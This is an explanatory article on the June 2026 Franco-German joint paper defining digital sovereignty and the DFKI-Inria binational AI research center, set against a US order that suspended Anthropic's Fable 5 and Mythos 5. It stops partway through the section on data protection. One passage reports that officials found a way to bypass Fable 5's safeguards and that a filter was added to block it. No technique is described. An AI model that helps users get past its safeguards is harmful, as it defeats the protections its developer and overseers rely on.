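# The Franco-German AI research center and joint definition of digital sovereignty (June 2026)

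## The two announcements and who made them

Two Franco-German announcements about digital technology came out of Paris in June 2026. On 17 June the German and French governments published a joint paper that defined digital sovereignty, roughly, as the ability to develop, use and control digital technology independently and securely, and to keep the final say over one's own processes. On 18 June two research institutes, DFKI in Germany and Inria in France, signed an agreement to found a binational center for artificial intelligence (AI). Both announcements came within a week after a US order barred foreign nationals from the newest models of the American AI company Anthropic. Commentators often describe them as a response to the order, but both were in preparation before it.

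The setting was VivaTech, which ran from 17 to 20 June. DFKI's *Working Together for Applied AI* (2026) describes it as an international high-tech and startup fair. In *VivaTech 2026* (2026), Business France, the French agency for exports and investment, expected nearly 180,000 visitors. Germany had a place of honor at this tenth edition, which probably helps explain why so many German officials were in Paris that week.

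The joint paper came from the two digital ministers, Karsten Wildberger of Germany and Anne Le Hénanff of France. According to the German digital ministry's press release, *Deutschland und Frankreich präsentieren gemeinsame Definition von digitaler Souveränität* (BMDS, 2026), a task force from Wildberger's ministry, the German Chancellery and a directorate of the French economy ministry had worked on the text over the preceding months. The paper is a political text without legal force. The two governments address it mainly to the European Commission, which drafts EU laws, and to the other EU member states.

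Wildberger and Le Hénanff also launched a forum on the same day, which is easy to confuse with the AI center. BMDS's *Franco-German Forum for the Future* (2026) describes a platform where companies, researchers and officials from both countries will work together on digital policy. Its first tasks include a catalogue of "sovereign alternatives" for buyers of digital products and a method for measuring what digital dependencies cost businesses. The two digital ministries coordinate the forum, so it belongs with the joint paper. It has no research staff and will not build AI.

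Different people announced the center a day later. According to DFKI's *Milestone for Europe's Digital Sovereignty* (2026), DFKI and Inria signed their agreement in front of the two research ministers, Dorothee Bär for Germany and Philippe Baptiste for France. A photograph in Deutschlandfunk's *Deutschland und Frankreich planen gemeinsames KI-Zentrum* (2026), a German public radio report, shows the ministers with the heads of the institutes, Antonio Krüger of DFKI and Bruno Sportisse of Inria, and the head of the Saarland's state chancellery. DFKI has one of its main sites in the Saarland, a small German state on the French border. The agreement was to set up the center, with the work of building it up to follow over the rest of 2026.

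The two announcements are separate, although they were made at the same fair, use similar language and involve the same two countries. Digital ministers backed the joint paper, which their governments published. Research ministers backed the center, but the parties to its agreement are two institutes. The two projects have no common budget. The governments state in the paper that it obliges no member state to invest and entails no additional public spending, and DFKI named no sum when it announced the center. Neither press release mentions the other event. The paper could shape EU law even if the center never produced anything, and the center could open regardless of how other EU governments respond to the paper.

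### The institutes and the ministries

DFKI, the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence, was founded in 1988. Unusually for a national research institute, it is a GmbH (a German limited company), run as a non-profit partnership between the state and private firms. The federal government, four German states, and several universities and large technology companies have seats on its supervisory board. DFKI's *Company Profile* lists about 960 researchers and administrators and 600 graduate students, who work on more than 560 projects. The center's main sites are in Kaiserslautern, Saarbrücken, Bremen, Lower Saxony and Darmstadt.

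Unusually, DFKI receives no basic grant from the state and has to win its income project by project. Its entry in the German parliament's register of lobbyists, Lobbyregister's *Detailansicht des Registereintrags* (2026), lists 24 public grants for 2024, totaling about €73 million. The federal research ministry gave the most, almost €27 million, followed by the economics ministry with €13.6 million and the European Commission with €9.8 million. Six German states together contributed about €13 million. DFKI also earns money from commercial work, and it received a little over €600,000 in gifts that year, most of it from Intel and Google's Irish subsidiary. The gifts were tiny compared with the public grants, but they suggest that American money is ordinary in European AI research, even at an institute that now presents its work as a foundation for European sovereignty.

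Inria is the French national institute for research in digital science and technology. The *Rapport d'évaluation d'Inria* (2024) by Hcéres, the French agency that evaluates research organizations, describes it as a public scientific establishment under the ministers for research and industry. The French state founded it in 1967 as part of the Plan Calcul, a government program to give France its own computing capacity. Sovereignty is therefore an old theme at Inria, and Sportisse still calls contributing to the nation's digital sovereignty its main mission. The institute is based in Rocquencourt, outside Paris, and runs nine research centers from Lille to Sophia-Antipolis.

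Inria is also the larger partner. Its *Rapport annuel 2024* (2025) reports spending of €312.8 million and a workforce equivalent to 3,013 full-time posts. Counts of Inria's people vary widely because most of its research teams are run jointly with universities and other bodies. At the end of 2022, Hcéres counted 4,742 people contributing to Inria's work, but 1,937 of them were employed by other organisations. A general state subsidy of €204.7 million supplied 63% of Inria's income in 2024, and the rest came mostly from research grants and contracts.

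The difference in funding probably matters more for a joint center than the difference in size. Inria receives roughly €200 million a year without competing for it, while DFKI depends on the projects it wins and needs a grant or a customer to pay for any staff time it gives to a new venture.

Wildberger heads Germany's Federal Ministry for Digital Transformation and Government Modernisation, known by its German abbreviation, BMDS. According to *France and Germany call for European AI sovereignty at VivaTech* (Davies, 2026), Wildberger told the audience that Germany wants to quadruple its AI capacity by 2030 under a national data center strategy and is also working on a sovereign cloud.

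The French arrangement is different. Le Hénanff is a minister delegate, a post below full cabinet rank. Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu* (2026), the record of a parliamentary hearing in May, lists her as responsible for AI and digital affairs under the minister for the economy, finance and industrial, energy and digital sovereignty. That minister, Roland Lescure, also spoke at the opening of VivaTech. The officials who worked on the joint paper for France came from the Direction générale des Entreprises (DGE), the economy ministry's directorate for business. DGE's *Rapport d'activité 2025* (2026) reports 674 staff at headquarters and 409 in the regions. They work on steel, tourism and village shops as well as telecoms and AI, and help to screen foreign investment in French companies. The French half of the task force was therefore made up of people who work on industrial policy every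 day, which may be one reason the joint paper covers European companies and jobs as well as secure computers for the state.

Any overlap in government between the two announcements is in Paris. Inria answers to both the research minister and the minister in charge of industry, and industry is a large part of the DGE's work. This administrative connection gives neither the paper nor the center authority over the other.

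### What there is to control

Arguments about digital sovereignty use a few terms that are easy to understand with an example, such as a town hall clerk who uses a computer program to summarize residents' letters.

The program on the clerk's screen is the application. It sends each letter to a model, the trained AI system that writes the summary. The model usually runs in the cloud, meaning on computers that the town hall or its software supplier rents over the internet from a company such as Amazon. Those computers are in a data center, a building full of servers with its own power supply and cooling. The servers contain the chips that do the arithmetic, such as graphics processors from the American company Nvidia. Engineers call all of this a technology stack, and each layer depends on the ones below it.

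Europe's position differs from layer to layer. It has a large supplier of business applications in the German company SAP and a well-known developer of models in the French company Mistral AI. According to BMDS, the two governments have a partnership with both firms and plan to introduce selected uses in their administrations between 2026 and 2030. On the cloud, Agence Europe's *Emmanuel Macron and Friedrich Merz reject any foreign interference* quotes the French president as saying "we are dependent". The European Commission is still trying to expand capacity in the lower layers. Digital Watch's *AI, sovereignty and infrastructure dominate the opening day of VivaTech 2026* (2026) reports that Commission vice-president Henna Virkkunen presented plans for more chip production and more data centers. A town hall could buy its application from SAP and its model from Mistral but still run both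 on American chips in an American company's cloud.

A dependency is critical if losing a foreign technology or supplier would do serious harm and the user could not replace it quickly. The summarizing program doesn't meet this definition, because if it fails, the clerk can read the letters while the town hall looks for another supplier. Chips are the standard example of a critical dependency. The governments warn in the joint paper that a disruption at any point in chip manufacturing could stop production at key suppliers. Lost manufacturing capacity is hard to replace quickly because a new chip factory takes more than a few weeks to build.

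Lock-in is a more gradual problem. The customer has an alternative but stays with the current supplier because switching would take too much time or money. For example, an administration that has used Microsoft Office for decades has built its documents, templates and staff habits around it. Germany has an alternative called openDesk, which a German company, Zendis, promotes for government use. Even so, heise online's *Sovereignty Summit* notes that when Chancellor Friedrich Merz promised "sovereign digital workplaces" for the federal administration within three years, he left open whether it would stop using Microsoft's product.

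A foreign government can also interfere directly. Extraterritorial law binds a country's companies or technology even when they operate abroad. The US order, for example, was addressed to an American company but could cut off an engineer in Munich who had a paid account and had broken no rule. Davies notes that it even applied to Anthropic's own foreign employees. If the supplier has to obey such a measure, the location of the user or the data center offers no protection.

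One partial remedy is an open-weight model. A model's weights, or parameters, are the numbers it acquires in training, and they determine how it responds. Most leading American developers keep the weights on their own servers and sell access to the model. The developer of an open-weight model publishes them, so anyone with suitable machines can download and run a copy. Mistral has released several such models. If the town hall kept a copy on its own computers, no supplier could switch it off remotely. But the town hall would still need chips and someone competent to run the system, with no guarantee that the developer would publish the next, better version.

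With the US order in mind, Wildberger told the VivaTech audience that sovereignty "means we can still act if things like that happen". Hardly anyone in the debate objects to that aim, but they disagree about what a country must control to achieve it. The German internet industry association, eco (2026), welcomed the joint paper but rejected blanket rules on a provider's country of origin, and wants to judge providers by whether they meet specific requirements. In *Sur le Franco-German Joint Paper on Digital Sovereignty*, written for CNLL, an association of French open-source software companies, Fermigier (2026) found that the joint paper included several of CNLL's long-standing positions and omitted others entirely. The town hall might have to choose between a European supplier, a contract it can leave, a model on its own machines and, at the most extreme, a European version of every layer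 down to the chips. These options differ enormously in cost, and each leaves something under foreign control or gives up something that foreign suppliers do better.

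## How the announcements were prepared and what the US order changed

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026, eight days before VivaTech opened. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the two share the same underlying model but have different safeguards. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and went on general release. Mythos 5 had fewer, and Anthropic offered it only to a small number of trusted partners for defending software against attackers.

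Fable 5 had been public for about three days when Anthropic received an export control directive from the US government at 5:21 pm US Eastern time on Friday 12 June, close to midnight in Paris and Berlin. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company had to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for any foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. Export controls can apply inside the country because American law can treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner on US soil as a "deemed export". In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), the law firm Greenberg Traurig described the directive as an escalation in the use of export controls on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at the time.

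The government's letter gave no details of the security concern, but Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards. The company complied, although it thought the finding too minor to justify a recall.

The directive did not require a general shutdown, according to CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* (2026). Anthropic switched both models off for everyone because the order took effect immediately and the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. Blocking users by location would not have worked, because some foreign nationals live in the US and some Americans live abroad.

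### How access came back

For two weeks Americans had no more access than Europeans. On 26 June, the US government allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 to some American organizations. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, puts the number at more than 100 companies and federal agencies, while Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, describes a small group of cybersecurity firms. In both accounts, access now depended partly on a user's country. Four days later Anthropic was still talking to the government about access for its other American and international partners.

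The Commerce Department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. Fable 5 became available again worldwide on 1 July, 19 days after the order. Some companies may have waited longer, since Anthropic gave no date for customers who use the model through Amazon, Google or Microsoft cloud services.

The US government attached conditions. Sobhan cites a letter, seen by Reuters, in which Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had agreed to look for and address security risks, work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity. Lutnick added that the department could reimpose the restrictions if circumstances changed or the company failed to meet its commitments. Anthropic also promised government testers earlier access to its most advanced models and set aside staff and computing power for joint research.

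Programmers in Germany got Fable 5 back on terms that Anthropic had settled with Washington, and with a new filter that Anthropic had added. The filter blocks the reported bypass in over 99% of cases, but it also blocks harmless requests more often during routine programming. An older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers the blocked requests instead.

The direct loss to European customers was probably small. They had used Fable 5 for only a few days, and Anthropic's other models kept working, so most customers could return to whatever they had used the week before. Companies that had already built Fable 5 into internal tools or automated agents had more work to do. Greenberg Traurig warned that such controls can also apply to any system that automatically passes requests to a restricted model, so a company may first have to find out where its own software uses the model.

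The damage to confidence was larger, because European customers had learned that Washington could withdraw without notice a model they were paying for. Lutnick's letter left open the possibility of a repeat. A second supplier was also affected. Sobhan reports that OpenAI, at the US government's request, limited its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners and delayed the full public launch.

### What the two countries had already prepared

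Both projects began long before the US order, but the two announcements came five and six days after it, so people understandably connect them to it.

| Date | Joint paper | Center |
|---|---|---|
| 16 October 2019 | | France and Germany declare that they will build a joint AI research network |
| 22 January 2020 | | DFKI and Inria sign a memorandum on cooperation |
| 29 August 2025 | Governments meeting in Toulon announce a sovereignty summit | Research ministries publish plans for closer cooperation on AI |
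| 18 November 2025 | Berlin summit leads to a joint task force | |
| 25 November 2025 | | DFKI and Inria hold a session on a "bi-national AI Research Powerhouse" |
| 9 June 2026 | MLex reports that the definition is coming | |
| **12 June 2026** | **US order** | **US order** |
| 15 June 2026 | | DFKI gives notice of the signing |
| 17 June 2026 | Governments publish the paper | |
| 18 June 2026 | | DFKI and Inria sign the agreement |

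The center grew out of a partnership that was more than six years old. The joint declaration of 2019 led to two calls for research proposals, in 2020 and 2022, and the two countries funded 29 projects with about €25 million in total, according to the German and French research ministries' paper *Future Cooperation in AI Research, Development, and Infrastructures* (BMFTR / MESR). DFKI and Inria made their own agreement in Saarbrücken in January 2020, when Bruno Sportisse was already running Inria. They chose the first anniversary of the Treaty of Aachen, in which France and Germany had renewed their promise to cooperate (DFKI, 2020).

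By June 2026, DFKI and Inria were also making an announcement at VivaTech, with sovereignty in the title, almost every year. DFKI (2023) advertised a joint "concept for Europe's digital sovereignty" at the 2023 fair. The two institutes renewed their research cooperation there in 2024, according to DFKI's *VivaTech 2024* (2024). The program in DFKI's *Impetus for Franco-German AI cooperation* (2025) included a talk on France and Germany as the driving force behind digital sovereignty.

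The plans became more ambitious in August 2025. The Franco-German ministerial council, a regular joint meeting of the two governments, met in Toulon, and the research ministries' paper formed an annex to the results. The ministries called for a "renewal and amplification" of the AI partnership. They justified it by pointing to the pace of AI since ChatGPT and to growing competition, with the American data center project Stargate and the Chinese developer DeepSeek as examples. They named Inria and DFKI among the key actors and made commitments in four fields:

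- **Ecosystem:** a way of governing the joint research network, with regular events and a common website
- **Talent:** support for existing and new training programs
- **Infrastructure:** closer links between supercomputers, possibly including a connection between the two largest
- **Strategic projects:** a process for choosing scientific priorities together

The ministries did not promise a joint center. The closest the annex comes is common governance and common projects, which either a permanent center or a committee could handle. The ministries quickly kept one of their smaller promises. DFKI's *German and French AI competence centres strengthen European AI sovereignty* (2025) describes how Inria and seven French AI centers joined their German counterparts' annual meeting for the first time, in Saarbrücken on 5 and 6 November.

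Later that month, in a fifteen-minute conference session on 25 November, the institutes presented a larger, binational project with technological sovereignty as one of its purposes. This was almost seven months before the US order. The program entry, Artefact's *Inria x DFKI* (2025), has the subtitle "Creating a bi-national AI Research Powerhouse" but does not mention a center or an agreement.

The earliest known public notice that names the center is DFKI's program for VivaTech, dated Monday 15 June, three days after the US order. The center is still very unlikely to have been a hurried response to the order, because DFKI had already booked both research ministers for a half-hour slot on the German stage on Thursday morning and gave the address of a website for the center. A response to the order would have required two public research institutes to think of a binational center, agree on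 it and secure both ministers over one weekend.

DFKI's press release of 18 June contains no evidence that the order influenced the wording of the announcement or made the ministers more eager to attend, though it might still have done either. DFKI presents the center as the next level of an existing partnership, and Dorothee Bär connects it to Germany's High-Tech Agenda and to the danger of Europe "being sidelined".

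### Where the joint paper came from

The dates are clearer for the joint paper, whose starting point was also Toulon. The governments adopted an economic agenda there, and CADE's *France and Germany unite on digital sovereignty, AI, quantum and cloud technologies* lists digital sovereignty among the agenda's main policy fields. They also announced the Summit on European Digital Sovereignty, which took place in Berlin on 18 November 2025. Chancellor Merz, President Macron and ministers from 23 member states attended, according to the German Federal Government's *Starting signal for a more independent Europe* (2025). Companies pledged more than €12 billion in investment.

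The task force was the most important result for the joint paper. France and Germany reported its creation to the other member states in a note of 2 December, the Council of the European Union's *Summit on European Digital Sovereignty* (2025), which also contains a warning about Europe's dependence on "a limited number of international providers". According to Digital Watch's *Europe ramps up bid for digital independence*, the task force was assigned to define what counts as a European digital service, develop indicators of sovereignty and shape policy tools for sectors such as cloud services and AI. The paper that the two governments published seven months later is roughly a definition with a list of criteria. The plans for Berlin also included the forum that Wildberger and Le Hénanff launched alongside the paper, as Digital Watch's *Summit on European Digital Sovereignty* (2025) shows.

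The best single piece of evidence is a news report from 9 June, three days before the order. In *France, Germany set to unveil joint ‘European digital service’ criteria*, published by MLex, a news service on regulation, Newman (2026) reported that the two countries would present their joint definition at VivaTech the following week. By coincidence, Anthropic released Fable 5 the same day. The governments had therefore already decided to publish, and had chosen the place and the week, when the model had been out for a few hours at most.

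The broader subject of digital sovereignty was there before the order. The governments' December note had already called the group a task force on European digital sovereignty, and the published text defines that term. Newman wrote about a definition of a "European digital service", which is much narrower, but probably took that label from the task force's assignment.

A late edit is harder to rule out. In the joint paper, the governments write about protection against "external coercion (whether through legal means or technological restrictions)" and say they want Europeans to keep access to state-of-the-art digital solutions. Both passages fit the order, but they also fit worries the two governments had expressed since Toulon. Only the earlier drafts could show whether somebody added a phrase in the last five days. The main ideas are certainly older. By Fermigier's account, the CNLL positions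 in the paper go back at least eighteen months. He is a lobbyist and has a reason to claim credit, but he could hardly do so if the ideas had first appeared the previous weekend.

The governments never name the order in the joint paper. This is weaker evidence than the dates, because two governments that want to keep cooperating with Washington might leave the order out even if it had influenced them. Their later account does at least match their earlier one. When the Franco-German Ministerial Council (2026) met again in Augustusburg on 17 July, the governments traced their joint position from the Berlin summit to VivaTech and again left the order out of their conclusions on digital sovereignty. Le Hénanff had given the same starting point in BMDS's press release, describing an intensive dialogue "since the Berlin summit".

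### The order as an argument

Politicians spoke more openly on stage at VivaTech. Davies reports that Wildberger, in his remarks on the suspension, also warned that "rules can change overnight". In his ministry's written statement that day, he called stronger digital sovereignty a geopolitical imperative but gave no example. Adding a paragraph to a speech on the morning of an event is much easier than reopening a text that officials from two countries have spent months negotiating.

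Wildberger also took a fairly moderate position, saying that sovereignty "is not isolation" but openness from a position of strength. He did not use the order to argue for something harsher, such as excluding American suppliers altogether. In the joint paper, the two governments likewise reject protectionism and say they want to keep working with trusted partners.

Reuters' *Europe frets about U.S. AI as tech world flocks to France* (2026) predicted that sovereignty would dominate both VivaTech and the G7 summit, which France was hosting the same week. It quoted Ana Paula Assis, a senior vice president at IBM, who expected the topic to be "top of mind". IBM is an American company, so the concern had evidently reached sellers as well as buyers. AFP's *Sovereignty fears to dog AI enthusiasm at France's Vivatech* (2026) said Washington had pushed technological dependency to the top of the agenda.

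The Innovator, a newsletter on technology and business, went further. It reported that several of Europe's largest companies and some governments announced at VivaTech that they were moving contracts from American to European suppliers, and it presented these moves as action following Wildberger's words. But a large company can hardly choose a new supplier, negotiate a contract and plan the migration in five days, although it can decide in that time to announce the switch.

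By contrast, the French AI and Digital Council's *Dependence Day?* (2026), a short note published on 15 June, was a response to the cut-off. It names both models in its title, analyzes the suspension and proposes ways to make Europe more autonomous. But the Council also wrote that the suspension revealed trends that had been "intensifying for some time", and that in recent months people had frequently invoked the threat of a "kill switch", a foreign power's ability to turn off a service. Some European lawmakers used the same term, according to Sobhan.

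The order made it much easier to explain the familiar warning about losing access to a foreign supplier. Before 12 June, ministers who wanted to justify spending more on a European supplier had to describe a hypothetical cut-off, but five days later they could cite a real one that everyone in the hall remembered. The order also brought general news reporters to a subject that MLex had been covering for specialists. Without it, a non-binding paper with six dimensions would probably have attracted far less interest.

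The US order started neither project, and there is no sign that it changed the joint paper's criteria or the center's program. The same is true of the European Commission's Tech Sovereignty Package, a set of proposals to reduce technological dependence, which came out a few days before the order. Electron Libre's *Fable 5*, a French commentary, calls the timing "almost cruel" because the Commission had just presented its plans when it had to comment urgently on a decision made in Washington. It criticizes Europe for having plenty of strategies but too few technological results, and the order did not change that. The task force and the two institutes had made their plans before anyone in Europe could lose access to Fable 5, so neither the paper nor the center was designed to replace it.

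## The joint definition and its six dimensions

The *Franco-German Joint Paper on Digital Sovereignty* (2026) is six pages long in English, followed by a French version. It defines digital sovereignty in a single sentence on the third page. Before that, the two governments explain why Europe should reduce its dependencies and list several things they do not intend to do. The text after the definition is mostly lists of criteria.

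In that sentence, the governments define digital sovereignty as the "capability and capacity" to develop, provide, use, adapt and control digital technology, including hardware, in an "independent, self-determined and secure manner". This is meant to help the EU, a state, an administration or a private organization act on its own and keep "final decision-making authority" over what it does.

### The definition phrase by phrase

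"Capability" and "capacity" overlap in English, and the governments do not explain the difference. Capability can sensibly be read as knowing how to do something, and capacity as having enough people and machines to do it. The town hall's IT department might be capable of running an open-weight model but lack the capacity to serve every office because it owns only one server. The distinction is probably not important, since the French version uses *capacité* for both.

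The five verbs matter more. Developing the clerk's summarizing program means building it, and providing it means running it as a service for others. The clerk only uses it. Adapting it could mean training the model further on the town's own forms. Control is the broadest because it covers who may use the program, when it changes and whether it keeps running.

A customer who pays for access to a closed American model can use it and do little else. With a copy of an open-weight model, the customer can also adapt it and has a good deal of control, but still hasn't developed anything. The governments do not specify whether an organization needs all five abilities. Hardly any organization could have them all, since a town hall, for example, won't design its own chips. The list makes more sense for Europe as a whole, with different organizations contributing different abilities. Fermigier also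 reads the definition as describing a capacity distributed among the EU, states, administrations and private organizations.

The phrase "independent, self-determined and secure" has a German precedent. Öffentliche IT, a German center for research on public-sector IT, defined digital sovereignty as the sum of the abilities and opportunities that individuals and institutions have to play their roles in the digital world *selbstständig, selbstbestimmt und sicher*. These three adverbs match the joint paper's phrase almost exactly, so the German officials may well have supplied the wording. The joint definition differs in leaving out individuals.

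Governments have differed on who can be digitally sovereign. The EU Member States' *Berlin Declaration for European Digital Sovereignty* (2025), adopted shortly before the November summit, applies the term to the EU and its member states. A note on the declaration from the Council of the European Union (2025) is worded more broadly, covering individuals, businesses and institutions. The joint paper falls between the two. It mentions citizens only later, in a criterion about basic digital skills.

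The inclusion of private organizations is contentious. Agence Europe's *Joint Declaration on Digital Strategic Autonomy and European Sovereignty*, an appeal by four associations representing business users of IT, calls sovereignty "a fundamental attribute of states and supranational organisations". On that view, a carmaker's problem with a supplier is not a sovereignty problem. Under the Franco-German definition, the carmaker's choice of cloud provider is a matter of digital sovereignty, even though the governments put no obligation on the company.

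"Final decision-making authority" (in French, *pouvoir ultime de décision*, "ultimate power to decide") is the phrase closest to the ordinary meaning of sovereignty, but it covers only an organization's own processes and activities. For the town hall, this would mean deciding for itself whether to accept an update or when to stop using the program. European customers of Fable 5 lacked this authority in June, because the decision to end their access was made in Washington and carried out in San Francisco.

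Lawyers usually take sovereignty to mean the ultimate authority to impose and enforce law. Verfassungsblog (2025), a German site on constitutional law, published a criticism of the Berlin declaration for overlooking this authority. The new definition answers the criticism only in part, because it covers having the final say over one's own processes but not the power to make others obey, which no private company has. The governments deal with enforcement separately, in the first of their six dimensions.

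The governments also qualify the definition. Sovereignty should fit the risks of the particular use and be "oriented towards technologically and economically competitive solutions". Requirements should rest on international comparisons, and Europeans should keep access to state-of-the-art products. A European product that is much worse than its American rival therefore should not be chosen just because it is European. The governments add that reducing dependencies should go together with trusted foreign partnerships. Le Monde Informatique's *Le couple franco-allemand s'accorde sur la souveraineté numérique* describes this as an important concession to the German approach.

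Other Franco-German texts soon used less precise wording. On 22 June the Franco-German Parliamentary Assembly's *Impulsions franco-allemandes pour le renforcement de la souveraineté numérique de l’Europe* (2026), a resolution by members of both parliaments, described digital sovereignty as Europe's ability to shape its digital transformation autonomously, in line with its values and interests. The members stressed that this was not autarky and that the market economy also applies to digital products. In July the Franco-German Ministerial Council summarized the joint position as strengthening Europe's capacity to act independently while preserving open markets, innovation and cooperation with trusted partners. Both versions omit the five verbs and the final say, which makes them easier to agree with but unusable for assessing a product.

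### The defensive and proactive halves

The two governments divide their approach into a defensive half and a proactive half. The defensive half covers protecting against foreign coercion and safeguarding strategic assets and sensitive data. The proactive half supports education, research and innovation, as well as European companies that develop and run digital technology. The idea is that Europeans can decide more freely if they have their own products to choose from.

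Encrypting a tax office's files so that its cloud provider cannot read them is a defensive measure. If the government helps a European cloud company grow so that the tax office has another provider, that is a proactive measure. The encryption might be in place within months, but the company needs years and could fail.

The two halves can conflict, although the governments call them complementary. If a ministry stopped buying anything that runs on an American cloud, a young European software company that rents its servers from Amazon would lose a customer, even though the proactive half is meant to help such companies grow.

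### What a buyer could check

The governments group the six dimensions differently. They call 3.1 and 3.2 "foundational", and put 3.3 under economic capabilities and 3.4 to 3.6 under technical and systemic capabilities. Strengths in one dimension can make up for deficits in another, depending on the context.

The joint definition gives most of its criteria as examples, with phrases such as "e.g." and "could include". Even the most concrete criterion is therefore firm only in the sense that someone could check it. The location of a company's headquarters can be checked in this way, while a scientific ecosystem "that can take the lead" is an aspiration.

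| Dimension | What a buyer could check | What is only an aim |
|---|---|---|
| 3.1 Implementing and enforcing | Headquarters of the top holding company; ownership shares | Standards that keep technologies interchangeable |
| 3.2 Designing, deploying and using | Whether users can help shape the product | European leadership in key technologies |
| 3.3 Economic value creation | Location of staff, research and operational control | European services that succeed worldwide |
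| 3.4 Protection of data | Nothing until the Commission sets a standard | The highest protection for the most sensitive data |
| 3.5 Substitutability and interoperability | Software bill of materials; open interfaces; exit plan | A change of supplier at reasonable cost |
| 3.6 Infrastructure resilience | Number and location of suppliers for key components | Enough sovereign data centers; competitive energy prices |

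### 3.1 Implementing and enforcing

The first dimension addresses the risk that Europeans set conditions for a supplier but cannot enforce them, perhaps because another government has more power over the company. Its best-known criterion concerns the provider's "top-holding company", which should have its headquarters in the EU. Headquarters in a trusted partner state are also acceptable, but only if certain conditions based on risk are met.

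The top holding company is the one at the head of a corporate group. The word "top" matters when the supplier is a subsidiary. If a town hall signs a contract with a German limited company that belongs to an American group, the supplier is German but the top holding company is American.

The criterion matters a great deal for an agreement mentioned by Le Monde Informatique, which Germany recently made with AWS, Amazon's cloud business. It provides for a cloud in Germany that is isolated from the rest of Amazon's infrastructure, with an investment of €7.8 billion. Because Amazon has its headquarters in Seattle, the service would meet the criterion only if the United States counted as a trusted partner state and the unspecified conditions allowed it. This criterion is the closest the governments come to the blanket rules on origin that eco rejects.

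The location of a company's headquarters reveals little about who owns the company or what it depends on. A group based in Paris could have mostly American shareholders and run its service on American servers. The governments therefore add transparency about ownership percentages, including those of subcontractors throughout the chain, and disclosure of economic, legal and technical dependencies on non-EU countries. But they set no limit on foreign ownership, and they let companies protect business and trade secrets, which could easily include the terms of a contract with a cloud or chip supplier.

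The European Commission had gone further two weeks earlier with its proposed *Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026), which includes four levels of assurance for public-sector cloud services. According to Inside Global Tech's *The EU Cloud and AI Development Act in Depth* (2026), an analysis by lawyers at Covington, a provider at the third level would have to be owned and controlled in the EU, with an exception for approved countries. The Paris company with American shareholders could meet the Franco-German headquarters criterion but fail this ownership and control requirement.

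Another criterion in 3.1 is legal and technical restrictions on foreign access to data and on data outflow, but only when the access or outflow is "critical to sovereignty". The governments don't say how to decide when it is. They also include compliance with EU law, which is already mandatory for suppliers in the EU, and the means to investigate and prosecute people who attack digital infrastructure.

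The last item in 3.1 is about international standards. The English version emphasizes "open source standards", while the French emphasizes *standards ouverts*, or open standards. Software is open source if anyone may read, change and share its code. An open standard is a published specification, such as a document format, that anyone may build into a product, even if the product's code is secret. Microsoft could support an open standard in Word without releasing Word's code, so buyers in Paris and Berlin might judge the same product differently.

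### 3.2 Designing, deploying and using technology

The second dimension is about a lack of knowledge, in laboratories as well as in purchasing departments. Europe could have plenty of suppliers and still lack people who understand what they sell. A public office without such people has to trust its supplier about what the product does, what it should cost and why it failed.

Its longest criteria concern research and how it reaches the market. The governments want a scientific ecosystem that can lead in fields such as AI, microelectronics, robotics and quantum technology. They want to fund research, help its results reach companies and administrations, and give startups better access to capital. They accept research with trusted partners outside the EU after an assessment of the risks and opportunities. These are aims for Europe as a whole, so they would be of little use to a buyer comparing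 two software licenses.

The more practical criteria concern users. Organizations should have enough competent staff to buy, develop and run digital products and to analyze the dependencies of the systems they already own. Europe should send enough experts to the bodies that write technical standards, or companies from elsewhere will write them. Users and workers' representatives should take part when an employer introduces new technology. This last criterion is unexpected in a text prompted mostly by geopolitics, but it fits the idea of self-determination.

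Users should also be able to take part directly in creating technology, especially through open source. Government office software is one example. If a programmer in a French ministry improves an open-source text editor, a German office can use the improvement without asking a supplier to build it. heise online describes openDesk, the German alternative to Microsoft Office, as closely related to La Suite numérique, which the French state uses. France, Germany and the Netherlands have signed a declaration of intent on free, open and interoperable software for public administration, according to DINUM, the French state's digital directorate.

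The DFKI–Inria center would fit the research criteria, although the governments do not mention it in the joint paper. In July the Franco-German Ministerial Council cited the two institutes' joint AI research as one example of cooperation on advanced technology, and promised to expand such cooperation to other EU member states.

### 3.3 Economic value creation

Europeans can use foreign technology competently and still send most of the money they spend on it abroad. Inside Global Tech, citing the Commission's new open-source strategy, reports that the EU spends €264 billion a year on proprietary IT products and services from the United States. Fermigier attributes the figure to an April 2025 study by the consultancy Astérès for Cigref, an association of large French companies that use digital technology. The figure is an estimate of spending and does not show how much of this technology Europeans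 could replace, or at what price.

The governments fear that Europe will remain "a continent of innovation with too few economic players of global scale". They want public purchasing to create demand for European products, so that suppliers can invest, hire skilled staff and improve what they sell. The indicators in 3.3 are meant to measure how much of a product's value comes from the EU. A service does well if it relies mainly on European suppliers and has its core development and critical support in the EU. The location of employees, research and operational control can serve as evidence of skilled employment.

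A supplier could document these facts, but the governments give no percentage for "predominant" and no formula for adding up the indicators. One of the items, better digital skills among European citizens, is desirable but does not measure the value added by a particular product.

The partnership with SAP and Mistral AI shows how the indicators might work. In BMDS's press release, Le Hénanff presented the first use cases as evidence that sovereign European AI can meet the needs of administrations and companies. An assessor would still have to check the supply chain for any American chips or cloud services, which would send part of the value to the United States, and decide whether the reliance on European suppliers was still predominant.

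The same indicators can also favor a foreign company. An American provider with a large research laboratory in Munich and thousands of employees in Europe could do well on jobs and research, whatever its result on the headquarters criterion in 3.1. A small European firm that buys most of its technology abroad might do poorly on both. The governments also accept "partial value creation" in trusted partner countries but don't specify a limit on the foreign share.

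### 3.4 Protection of data

The fourth dimension is the shortest, with a single paragraph and no list of criteria. It covers the risk that outsiders obtain sensitive data, either by breaking in or by using a foreign law to make the provider hand it over. For example, a hospital might keep its patient records with a provider whose home country can order it to release them. Even excellent protection against hackers would not stop this, because the provider would be releasing the records to comply with the law.

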